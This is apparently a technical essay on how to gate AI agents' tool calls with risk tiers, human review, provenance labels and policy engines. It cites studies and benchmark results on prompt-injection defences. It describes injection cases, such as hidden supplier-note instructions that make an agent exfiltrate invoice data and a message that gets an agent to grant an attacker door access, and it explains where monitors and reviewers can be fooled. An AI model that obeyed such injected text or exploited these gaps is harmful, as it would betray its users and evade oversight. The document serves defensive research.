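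An example with invented numbers shows when a review is worth its cost. Suppose 1% of emailed approval claims are forged, paying on a forged claim loses 3,000 euros, and blocking a genuine one costs 20 euros in delay and annoyance. A review costs 5 euros in staff time, catches 90% of forgeries, and approves every genuine claim.

| Response | Calculation | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0.01 × 3,000 | €30.00 |
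| Block | 0.99 × 20 | €19.80 |
| Ask a person | 5 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 3,000 | €8.00 |

Asking costs the least by far, although one in ten forged claims still gets through. Randomising between executing and blocking would not help, since its average cost is always between €19.80 and €30.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the general rule of choosing the response with the lowest expected loss to robots that may execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The operator first fills in a table of losses. In Derner's table, the loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, refuse it when that probability is below 2/5, and ask about it when the probability is in between.

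In tests with written instructions, Derner's system executed none of the 142 unsafe ones. But it estimates the probabilities from a language model's answers about each instruction, and those answers depend on what the model observes. If a safe and an unsafe instruction come with identical observations, they get the same estimate and response. The loss table specifies which error the operator prefers to risk, but it can't be used to distinguish the two instructions.

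### How well people review

The assumed 90% is optimistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who looks only at the request has little reason to refuse.

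Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions, using one of four screens. One showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, and a third also included the user's restrictions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence into one statement, for example that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. The last column below puts the volunteers' error rates for three of these screens into the invented refund example:

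| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Cost of asking, per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | €23.2 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | €17.2 |
| Facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | €15.1 |

With only a short description, asking does worse than blocking every request. The sum of the two error rates also indicates how much the evidence helped. It would be 100% for a reviewer with no useful information, as in the theorem. Here it falls from 63.3% with the short description to 38.3% with the arranged facts.

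The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, since Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that the arrangement had no effect. The costs are also rough because the volunteers weren't judging refunds, and half the requests they saw were bad. A reviewer who sees one bad request in a hundred will probably miss a larger share of them, as people generally do when they search for something rare.

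Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found that people often approve an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They let through about 60% of the seven, and had personally approved nine out of ten of the ones that got through. Moving an action into the "wait" tier achieves little if the person then approves it without learning anything new.

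### When the attacker changes the odds

The calculation treats the share of forged claims as fixed, but attackers can change it. If q is that share, the average costs in euros with the original reviewer are 3,000q for executing, 20(1 − q) for blocking and 5 + 300q for asking.

| Forged share | Execute | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €3.00 | €19.98 | €5.30 | Execute |
| 1% | €30.00 | €19.80 | €8.00 | Ask |
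| 5% | €150.00 | €19.00 | €20.00 | Block |
| 10% | €300.00 | €18.00 | €35.00 | Block |

Executing is cheapest when the share of forged claims is below about 0.19%, and blocking is cheapest when it is above about 4.7%. Suppose the company receives 990 genuine claims and 10 forged ones in a year. An attacker who sends another 39 forgeries pushes the share past the upper boundary. The company's cheapest response is then to block all emailed claims, so the attacker can cost it 19,800 euros in rejected genuine claims without receiving a payment.

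Attackers can also benefit from waiting. If forgeries become rare enough that the company starts to execute claims automatically, the next forgery will succeed immediately. The tier should therefore depend on what attackers could do after the company adopts it, for which last year's share of forgeries is a poor guide.

An attacker can also wear out the reviewer with extra requests, without forging anything. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the reviewer was still fully reliable and stopped it.

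Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence from real work, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, they approved more of this code and put less effort into their comments, while approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents or justified trust could explain part of the rise, so the paper treats the pattern as suggestive. In the refund example, if 1% of requests are forged and a reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, asking costs 20 euros per request, slightly more than refusing everyone.

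## Restricting rules to facts whose origin can be checked

A company can leave its reviewers with many fewer of these decisions by changing which facts its rules depend on. For example, it can require a recorded approval for refunds. The same change works for the invoice rules, and the company can calculate how much the assistant may still do alone when some facts can still be forged.

### The robust tier

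Suppose the policy engine assumes the worst about every attribute that an attacker or the agent can set. The robust tier of an action, to give the result a working name, is the strictest tier over all values its forgeable attributes could take. Write b ~ a when the attribute records a and b agree on every attribute that nobody can forge. Then

R(c, a) = the strictest of the tiers P(c, b) over all records b with b ~ a

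In pay(3000, DE-9038) with the real bank, the payee is known and has no fraud flag, but the amount is too high for R1. If a manager has approved the payment, R2 gives "run and notify". Otherwise, no rule applies and the payment waits.

If the approval comes from the text of an email, it may be real or invented, so the engine has to consider both values and the robust tier is "wait for human approval". If it comes from a protected record that shows an approval, only one value is possible and the robust tier is "run and notify". The table shows what happens to this approved payment when exactly one attribute is forgeable:

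| Forgeable attribute | Possible tiers | Robust tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run and notify | Run and notify |
| Environment | Run and notify | Run and notify |
| Manager's approval | Run and notify, wait | Wait |
| Payee is known | Run and notify, wait | Wait |
| Fraud flag | Run and notify, refuse | Refuse |

Like the earlier table of false facts, this one omits the amount.

Under the last row, the company would have to refuse every payment to every supplier, however small. R3 refuses every payment to a flagged payee, so if an attacker can set the flag to either value, "refuse" is always among the possible tiers. Refusing everything is too pessimistic if outsiders can raise the flag but not clear it, because a reading of "no flag" must then be true. In that case, the engine needs to consider only the true values that could have produced the reading.

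If the protected attributes are correct, the robust tier is at least as strict as the tier that the true values would give, because it is the strictest P(c, b) over all records b with b ~ a, and the true record is one of them. No milder policy that ignores the forgeable attributes can guarantee this. Such a policy gives the same tier for every b with b ~ a, so to be safe for all of them it must be at least as strict as the strictest P(c, b).

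The calculation also shows which rules are worth keeping. If approvals can be forged, every real payment between 500 and 5,000 euros waits or may be refused, exactly as if the company had deleted R2.

### Noninterference, integrity and endorsement

The robust tier of a given call stays the same whatever an attacker writes into the forgeable attributes. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, which means that changing certain inputs never changes certain outputs. An attacker can still influence which calls the assistant proposes. A forged invoice may lead it to propose pay(320, NL-4471) when the company owes that supplier nothing, and the payment runs under R1 because every attribute that R1 reads is true.

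Noninterference can be too strict to apply to everything an agent does. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain that once an agent had read anything secret, noninterference would essentially forbid all later calls with effects that outsiders can observe. Their system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying secret data to outsiders. Outsiders may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if the assistant postpones payments only when the bank balance is low, suppliers can infer that the balance is low.

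Biba's integrity model, from the 1970s, concerns trust instead of secrecy. It assigns integrity levels to data and programs, and keeps low-integrity data from affecting high-integrity data. In its low-water-mark version, a program's level drops when it reads less trustworthy data. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) adapts this version for AI agents. If a purchasing assistant opened an outside email, its level would drop immediately and it could make no further payments in that task.

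The robust tier is more permissive because it checks only the attributes that affect the tier. After reading the same email, the assistant can still pay 320 euros to NL-4471, as long as outsiders cannot write to the supplier register or the fraud list. But unlike Biba, the robust tier does not protect against an email that changes which supplier the assistant decides to pay.

Since most work involves some outside information, integrity systems also need endorsement, the deliberate decision to treat a checked value as trusted. For example, when an email announces a supplier's new account number, a clerk can call the supplier on the phone number already in the register, confirm the change and then enter it. The company then trusts the account number because of the call, whereas one copied straight from the email could have been forged.

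### Labels that follow the data

To use these ideas, software must track where values come from, including values that it computes from others. FIDES does this by attaching labels to data. Its simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and only those allowed to read every part may read the combined data. If purchasing and finance may read the supplier register, and finance and legal may read a contract, only finance may read a summary of both.

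A language model makes this harder, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped its output. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context. After the model has read one invoice, even an account number it copies correctly from the register counts as untrusted.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the task:

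1. A tool returns a result. If the result would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.
3. If someone has to interpret the contents, a second, quarantined model does so. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
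4. Before each consequential call, the policy engine checks the label on the decision to make the call and the label on each argument.

The purchasing assistant's planner could request a payment of the invoice's total to the account in the register without seeing either value. The policy would require a trusted decision and a trusted account number, but accept an untrusted amount. R1 would still check that the amount is at most 500 euros.

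CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates the plan from the data more strictly. One model writes the sequence of tool calls using only the user's request, and a quarantined model processes text from outside. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents when it needs to, but the planner's context is untrusted from then on, which restricts its later calls.

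In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES, so hiding data alone was not enough. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Both models were old by late 2026.

#### The cost in completed tasks

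Kolluri and colleagues report that policies of this kind can reduce AgentDojo task completion by up to 30%. They consider the comparison behind this figure unfair because it sets an agent that never asks for help against an unprotected agent that runs everything. Many products ask a person to approve each consequential call, and labels can show that some of those calls are safe and need no approval.

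To measure this, Kolluri and colleagues counted how many tasks each design completed without asking anyone and how many approvals it needed for the tasks it completed. They also built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES in which the planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid calls that would need approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Design | Tasks completed without a person | Approvals needed in total |
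|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels on all data | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

The approval counts come from runs without attacks, under the assumption that a person would approve every call in a successful run. They measure how often the software interrupts someone but don't show how well that person decides.

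Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. Normally the user would have to approve each call, but if the user endorses the email before the planner reads it, the planner can make all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious job in the list has approved that one too. Kolluri and colleagues do not offer this shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the particular call.

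The benefit depends on how much the agent has to read. On WASP, where users only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. The planner never needed to read the untrusted text to decide what to do next.

### Protecting individual arguments

A fixed plan does not necessarily protect the arguments of its calls. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated this on CaMeL with an agent that controls a front door. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the message also contained an instruction to use an attacker's ID, and the agent granted access to the attacker without any change to the planned sequence of calls.

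CaMeL can also check policies on arguments. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have stopped this attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, which told the agent to take the ID from a message. To stop the attack and still carry out the request, the system needs an independent source that links the daughter to her ID.

In the policy language Agenra, such a source is called a designated lookup. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice. The policy contains a placeholder for Alice's address and specifies which directory lookup may fill it, with which arguments, and which field of the result contains the address. The agent may send the report only to the address in the placeholder.

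Text from any other tool cannot fill the placeholder, even if it looks like a directory entry. If a later lookup returns a different address or a malformed result, Agenra invalidates the placeholder for the rest of the task. A failed lookup leaves the placeholder unchanged.

The company could fill a similar placeholder with a supplier's account number from the register. If a forged invoice gave a different account number and the assistant tried to pay that account, the call would match no permission. Agenra compares the account number in the call with the one from the register, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant copied the correct number from the register or from the invoice.

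#### Where the content of a message came from

Comparing values works for an address because only one address is correct. Many texts could be an acceptable summary of the report, so Agenra checks the text's origin instead. An argument-origin rule specifies which tool must have produced a particular argument. Here, the email body must come from Sanitize, a tool that selects the report's public fields.

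Agenra stores each tool result under its own identifier. The agent refers to results by these identifiers, and the monitor uses them to look up the value and the call that produced it. The same words from another tool do not satisfy the rule. A policy can name tools, such as one that copies text, whose output keeps the origin of its input. If a tool merges different results, the output loses that origin. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that the check matches this definition.

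The researchers' first policy for the report had no origin rule. It required Alice's address and a body labelled "public", but an attacker's unrelated text can also be public. When they replayed calls they had recorded during agent trials, this policy admitted five whose body did not come from Sanitize. None of the live attacks had exploited the gap. After they added the origin rule, Agenra rejected all five calls and still accepted all six legitimate orders of the delivery steps.

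The new rule left another gap because it covered only the last step. An agent could put the attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result, which then had the required origin. A second rule closes this gap by requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the confidential report. Agenra enforced each version of the policy as written, so proofs about its monitor could not reveal that a rule was missing.

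The live trials took place before the researchers added any origin rule. Fixed attacks made an unprotected agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs with a Qwen model and in 1 of 20 with a Hermes model. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a check the researchers wrote by hand for this task. In separate tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without protection, so those tests show no benefit from Agenra.

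Shivakumar and colleagues also implemented the report's requirements with CaMeL's policy engine. Both versions gave the required result in all 384 test sequences. The CaMeL version needed nine changeable fields and 13 branches in its code, compared with one field and three branches for Agenra, because the developer had to write code to track recipients, quotas and approvals. The choice between them may therefore matter more for maintaining and checking a policy than for what the policy can enforce.

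### Tracking who influenced a call

Labels on individual values require every tool to report its inputs and outputs accurately. SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues propose, needs less detail because it labels whole tools, agents and databases. A tool's attributes describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each flow of information.

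A rule specifies a path through this graph and what to do if it occurs. For example, one rule denies a call when a path leads from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that performs a moderately or highly sensitive write. A path can pass through other agents and still match a rule. In Ji and colleagues' demonstration, a search agent from an untrusted developer asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the path began at the untrusted agent, even though the lock agent was trustworthy.

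SEAgent used four rules to reduce the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. It also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The evidence on attacks between agents is weaker because it consists of case studies.

Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms on a different set of tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the alarms, but it would also give attackers a way past the rule, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

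The rule would cause far more false alarms for the purchasing assistant. Invoices are unfiltered outside content and payments are sensitive writes, so the rule would deny every payment that follows an invoice. SEAgent lets a company write more specific rules that check arguments, for example to exempt payments to registered accounts. However, SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, whereas Cedar would deny it.

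#### Requiring everyone's permission

Conflux uses a company's existing permissions instead of trust labels. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ava chose the action and Ben supplied the value, so both influenced the call. Conflux allows the update only if both have permission to make it. If an outsider had written the report, the outsider would need permission too.

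In Conflux, more influence can therefore never give an agent more authority. As Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out, this resembles Biba's low-water-mark rule, but Conflux records who influenced the call instead of lowering a single integrity level, so someone can be trusted for one action and not for another.

They prove that no call goes ahead if anyone who influenced it lacks permission. The theorem has five conditions:

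- Every consequential call passes through Conflux, which also applies the company's other checks.
- The record includes everyone who influenced the call, even by affecting which tool the model chose, and copying text never removes its earlier authors.
- The software applies the permission rule correctly.
- The system checks the exact call again just before it runs, so neither the call nor the permissions can change in between.
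- The list of people is known and not empty.

A separate calculation on 351 invented cases of delegated work shows how much the second condition matters. The agent could complete the task safely in 208 cases, and misuse of someone's authority was possible in 48.

| Whose permission the system checks | Safe tasks refused | Misuse possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
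| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

In symbolic cases with no language model, accurate records removed all the unnecessary refusals without allowing any misuse. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have not tested Conflux on agents whose calls have real effects, and they make no claim about how many tasks it would let an agent complete.

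The rule is very strict for the purchasing assistant. Conflux would block any payment based on a supplier's invoice, because the supplier influences the payment but has no permission to make payments from the company's account. Giving suppliers that permission would satisfy the rule but remove most of its value. Instead, the company would need to endorse the invoice, for example by matching it to an order and a delivery, and let the payment depend on the company's own records.

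The order in which an agent reads things also affects which actions it can take. If the assistant opens an outsider's email before paying a bill from the company's records, the outsider's lack of permission can block the payment. If it pays first, or reads the email in an isolated subtask, the payment can go ahead. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning tasks in this way, but such planning does not help when a single call needs information from someone who lacks permission.

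### A tier for the whole session

A simpler approach avoids tracking individual values. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers three properties of an agent's session:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in a session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them. The attributes in this tier rule describe how the developer set up the session, so an attacker cannot change them with a persuasive email unless the agent can change its own tools or settings.

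The purchasing assistant reads invoices, uses the company's bank account and sends money, so it has all three properties and its payments would have to wait for approval. To let it work alone, the company would have to remove one of the properties. It could limit the assistant to input from trusted senders, or have the assistant prepare payments for a clerk to send.

Meta also accepts partial restrictions. In its example of an email assistant, allowing messages only to trusted recipients counts as removing property C. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can pay only registered accounts might qualify. Someone has to judge whether each restriction is strong enough, so the rule is not fully mechanical.

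An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injected instruction might still reach the private data, but the agent would have no way to send the data out.

Like a fixed tier, the rule ignores the size of a payment. Meta presents it as a supplement to other controls and warns that it does not prevent ordinary mistakes by the agent or stop users from confirming warnings without reading them. Some useful agents work in the background, where asking a person is impractical, and Meta hopes that automated oversight can eventually replace human approval for them.

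### Where provenance is not enough

Provenance shows where a value came from, but the value can still be false. In the report example, if someone breaks into the directory and changes Alice's address, Agenra will follow its policy and send the report to the wrong person. Likewise, a criminal who deceives the clerk maintaining the supplier register can receive payments under R1.

Despite this objection, a company can protect one register more easily than every email its assistant reads. It can require a phone call and a second employee for each new account number, which would be too much work for every invoice. But one successful deception can then release many payments, so limits such as the weekly total remain useful.

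The record of origins may also be incomplete. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a gateway that delivers a genuine message from one person but suppresses a conflicting message from another. For example, an attacker who controls a mail filter could deliver a supplier's invoice and hide its later cancellation. The attacker would have influenced the agent, but a record that lists only the invoice's author would omit the attacker. Conflux's theorem excludes this case by requiring the record to include such intermediaries. Under Conflux's rule, however, the mail filter's operator would then need permission to make the payment.

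Untrusted labels also spread. Each result an agent reads can lower the trust level of its context but never raise it, so a long task may leave the agent unable to do much. Hidden variables, separate labels for each argument and more accurate records all help, as the results for FIDES and Conflux show. Costa and colleagues also point to methods that estimate which messages influenced a model's response, so the response doesn't have to inherit every label. Even so, the best design in Kolluri and colleagues' test with o3-mini completed only 59.1% of tasks without involving a person.

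Some tasks require outside information because the right action depends on it. An assistant cannot do the jobs listed in an email without finding out what they are, or pay an invoice correctly without the amount. For amounts, the company can accept an untrusted value and limit the possible loss, as R1 does.

FIDES can also limit an attacker's influence by restricting the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to a choice from a short list. A policy may endorse such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. The attacker can then change the answer but cannot pass further instructions to the planner. This works well when every possible answer is harmless, as when sorting an email into one of three folders. It does not make an emailed approval safe, because a forged "yes" is enough to satisfy R2.

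## Facts that only a language model can extract

Many risk tiers must rely on a model's answers, because no register records whether a payment serves the clerk's request or whether a message contains sensitive information.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) analysed written policies for specialised agents in three benchmarks and found that simple checks, such as validating an argument or asking the user to confirm, could enforce many of the requirements without a model's judgment. When a requirement depends on facts that only a language model can extract, some systems have the model fill in a fixed set of fields and leave the decision to rules that a solver has checked in advance.

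### Three levels of record

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, develop this compromise as a defence against prompt injection. Their system intercepts each tool call and describes the call and its context as a set of records. A record is an attribute with a finite list of possible values, and it belongs to one of three levels:

| Level | Where the value comes from | Example in ActGov | Example for the purchasing assistant |
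|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | Software reads structured data | Whether the action is on a high-risk list | Whether the amount is at most 500 |
| Model-extracted | Usually, a language model picks from a fixed list | Where an argument came from | Whether the account number came from the clerk or from an invoice |
| Composed | Logic combines other records | Whether a bill payment involves an unnecessary look at the bank balance | Whether money would go to an account that only an invoice mentions |

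The extracting model chooses the origin of a call's argument from a list of six: the user named it, it comes from a trusted document belonging to the task, it follows from the task's context, it comes from untrusted injected content, the agent's model generated it, or its origin is unknown. The extracting model does not decide whether the call runs, so text hidden in an invoice can influence that decision only through the call that the agent proposes and the values in the records.

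### Three layers of rules and a solver query

ActGov's rules fall into three layers:

- **Task permissions** limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
- **Hard invariants** apply to every task. One of them refuses any action whose target came from untrusted injected content.
- **Procedural obligations** cover uncertain cases, such as an argument that the agent's model generated, and send the call for approval or escalate it.

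A language model drafts these rules before deployment, using descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks and examples of attacks that got through. Its instructions allow evidence from attacks to restrict permissions but never to grant new ones. The Z3 solver then searches for a set of records r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

The first part requires every record to have a value from its list, the second requires v to be the decision that the rules give for r, and the third requires the result to violate a safety assertion. For the purchasing assistant, the assertion might be that no payment runs if the account number came from untrusted content. Any solution the solver finds is a gap in the rules, and the model revises them. ActGov deploys the rules only when the solver returns "unsat" for every assertion. The rules then stay fixed, and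 no solver runs while the agent works.

### What the solver takes as given

As with Cedar, the proof covers the rules but not the accuracy of the records. Zhang and colleagues list the records that a language model helps to produce, including the origin of an argument. The proof therefore guarantees a refusal when the origin is recorded as "untrusted injected content", but not that an account number supplied by an attacker will be recorded that way. FIDES avoids this problem because software attaches its labels.

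Eight of the 19 rules in the catalogue depend on at least one value that a language model helped to produce, judging by the main records the catalogue lists for each. None of the 19 grants permission, so a wrong answer from the model can disable a protection but cannot authorise a tool outside the task. This restriction helps when an injected instruction calls for a tool the task doesn't need. It helps the purchasing assistant much less, because its task permits payments and the origin of the account number may be the only fact that separates a genuine invoice from a forged one.

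The company could assume the worst, as the robust tier does, and consider all six possible origins for each account number. "Untrusted injected content" would always be one of them, so the assistant could never pay anyone. ActGov is useful only if the model's answers are at least somewhat reliable, and only experiments can measure how reliable they are.

### Results on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack). Each of its 629 security tests pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a particular account.

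Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences look more practical than they are. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and its documents rarely contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore everything else. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, which combine with 28 attack goals to give 560 tests. Every task requires replanning and contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt to log in at checkout. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

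For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used half the pairs of task and attack to develop rules and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
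|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, adapted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% |

The completion figures come from runs without an attack. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced completion most for DeepSeek-v4-pro, while the other three models lost between zero and 3.4 percentage points. The security result rests on few successful attacks, since 8.6% and 0.7% of the 280 attacks in AgentDyn's test half are about 24 and two. Because the researchers split pairs of user tasks and attacks, the same task may occur in both halves with different attacks, which would make the test easier than one with new tasks.

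CaMeL's scores should be read with caution because Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their own test system. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that the CaMeL developers' main configuration completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. Different models may explain part of the gap between that 77% and Zhang and colleagues' 20.4%, but the adaptation may also have weakened CaMeL. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is more credible because Li and colleagues ran its official code with four other models and also measured zero for each. They attribute this result to CaMeL's fixed plan. In their tests, Progent completed between 3% and 25% of tasks.

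#### Rules for unfamiliar tasks

The rules transferred poorly between the two benchmarks. The agent completed 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, because the system refused nearly everything it did not recognise.

This is partly because the rules reflect the tasks that produced them. Only eight of the 19 rules are active for both benchmarks. One of the AgentDyn rules stops the agent from checking the bank balance after a payment unless the user's task requires it. That is sensible for the tasks in that benchmark but would obstruct an assistant that reconciles accounts.

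The choice of model for drafting the rules also affected how many tasks the agent completed. In a version without human review, three models each drafted rules from the same examples. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded under any of the three sets, but the agent completed 53.3% of tasks under one set and 31.7% and 28.3% under the others. The solver's assertions concern what the rules must prevent, so rules can satisfy all of them and still block half of a company's work.

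### Whether the attacks targeted the extractor

Zhang and colleagues used attacks from the two benchmarks, which try to make the agent act for the attacker. They report none designed to make the extracting model fill in a false value. An attacker who knew about ActGov would also try to make an account number look as if the user had supplied it. The adaptive emails that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often worked by falsifying this fact, the source of a permission.

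Tests with fixed attacks can overstate how well other defences work too. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new injections for each defence. Five defences had kept the standard attacks' success rates near zero on an agent using GPT-4o mini. The new attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. Li and colleagues describe their own attacks in AgentDyn as weak against the newest models.

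*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) provides the closest available evidence on extractors. It tested language models that select a policy for the agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks did, and in none from three other settings. Choosing a policy resembles choosing a value for a record because in both, the model can give only certain answers and an attacker benefits from a wrong one. But the two tasks may differ in difficulty, so 10% is not an estimate for ActGov.

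A simple, direct test would be to take forged invoices, give an attacker repeated attempts to change the "origin" record, and count how often the record ends up wrong. Researchers could report this error rate next to the proof.

### Letting a model write the policy

In ActGov, the rules stay fixed and a model supplies some of the facts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to write the rules. For each user task, the model lists the permitted tool calls, with conditions on their arguments, and ordinary software enforces the list. The model can revise the list as the agent gets more information. For instance, once a lookup returns the user's Slack name, the revised list may allow messages only to that name.

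An injected instruction could influence such a revision, so a solver compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other revision would allow something new, so it needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes.

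However, the guarantee depends on the initial policy, which the model wrote, and on whoever approves expansions. In the main AgentDojo experiment, the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, but monotonic confinement could not have contributed, because nothing prevented the policy from growing. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would not require constant attention.

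A policy based on the user's request cannot contain facts that the request leaves out. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open model, and the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account. The model had no account number to put in the policy, so the policy allowed the attacker's number.

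Yu and colleagues' competing system, NOMOS, uses a language model only to translate a company's written policy into rules before deployment. While the agent works, software takes facts from tool results and the user's messages and ignores the agent's own claims. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in past transactions. This rule blocked every attempt to pay the attacker's account directly, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

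### Reading only the user's request

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) limit what the extracting model can read. Their gateway turns the user's request into a short-lived "intent certificate" with the permitted kinds of action, the resources they may affect, limits on their effects, a confidence score and an expiry time. Only the user's authenticated message can authorise anything. Emails, attachments and tool results may help the agent plan, but they cannot add to the certificate.

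For the request "pay the paper supplier's invoice of 320 euros", a certificate could permit one payment to that supplier of at most 320 euros. If a forged invoice led the agent to propose 3,200 euros, the gateway would block the payment, even if a manager had approved larger payments to the supplier. A certificate for "pay this week's invoices" would specify no supplier or amount, so it would limit the agent's authority much less.

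The design gives two guarantees of different strength. The gateway accepts a call only if the company's ordinary policy also permits it:

permitted with the certificate ⇒ permitted by the ordinary policy

This holds no matter how badly the model interprets the request, as long as every call passes through the gateway. The stronger guarantee that the agent stays within the user's request also requires that the certificate is no broader than the request and that the gateway correctly predicts the effects of each call. Zhu and Wang list both as assumptions.

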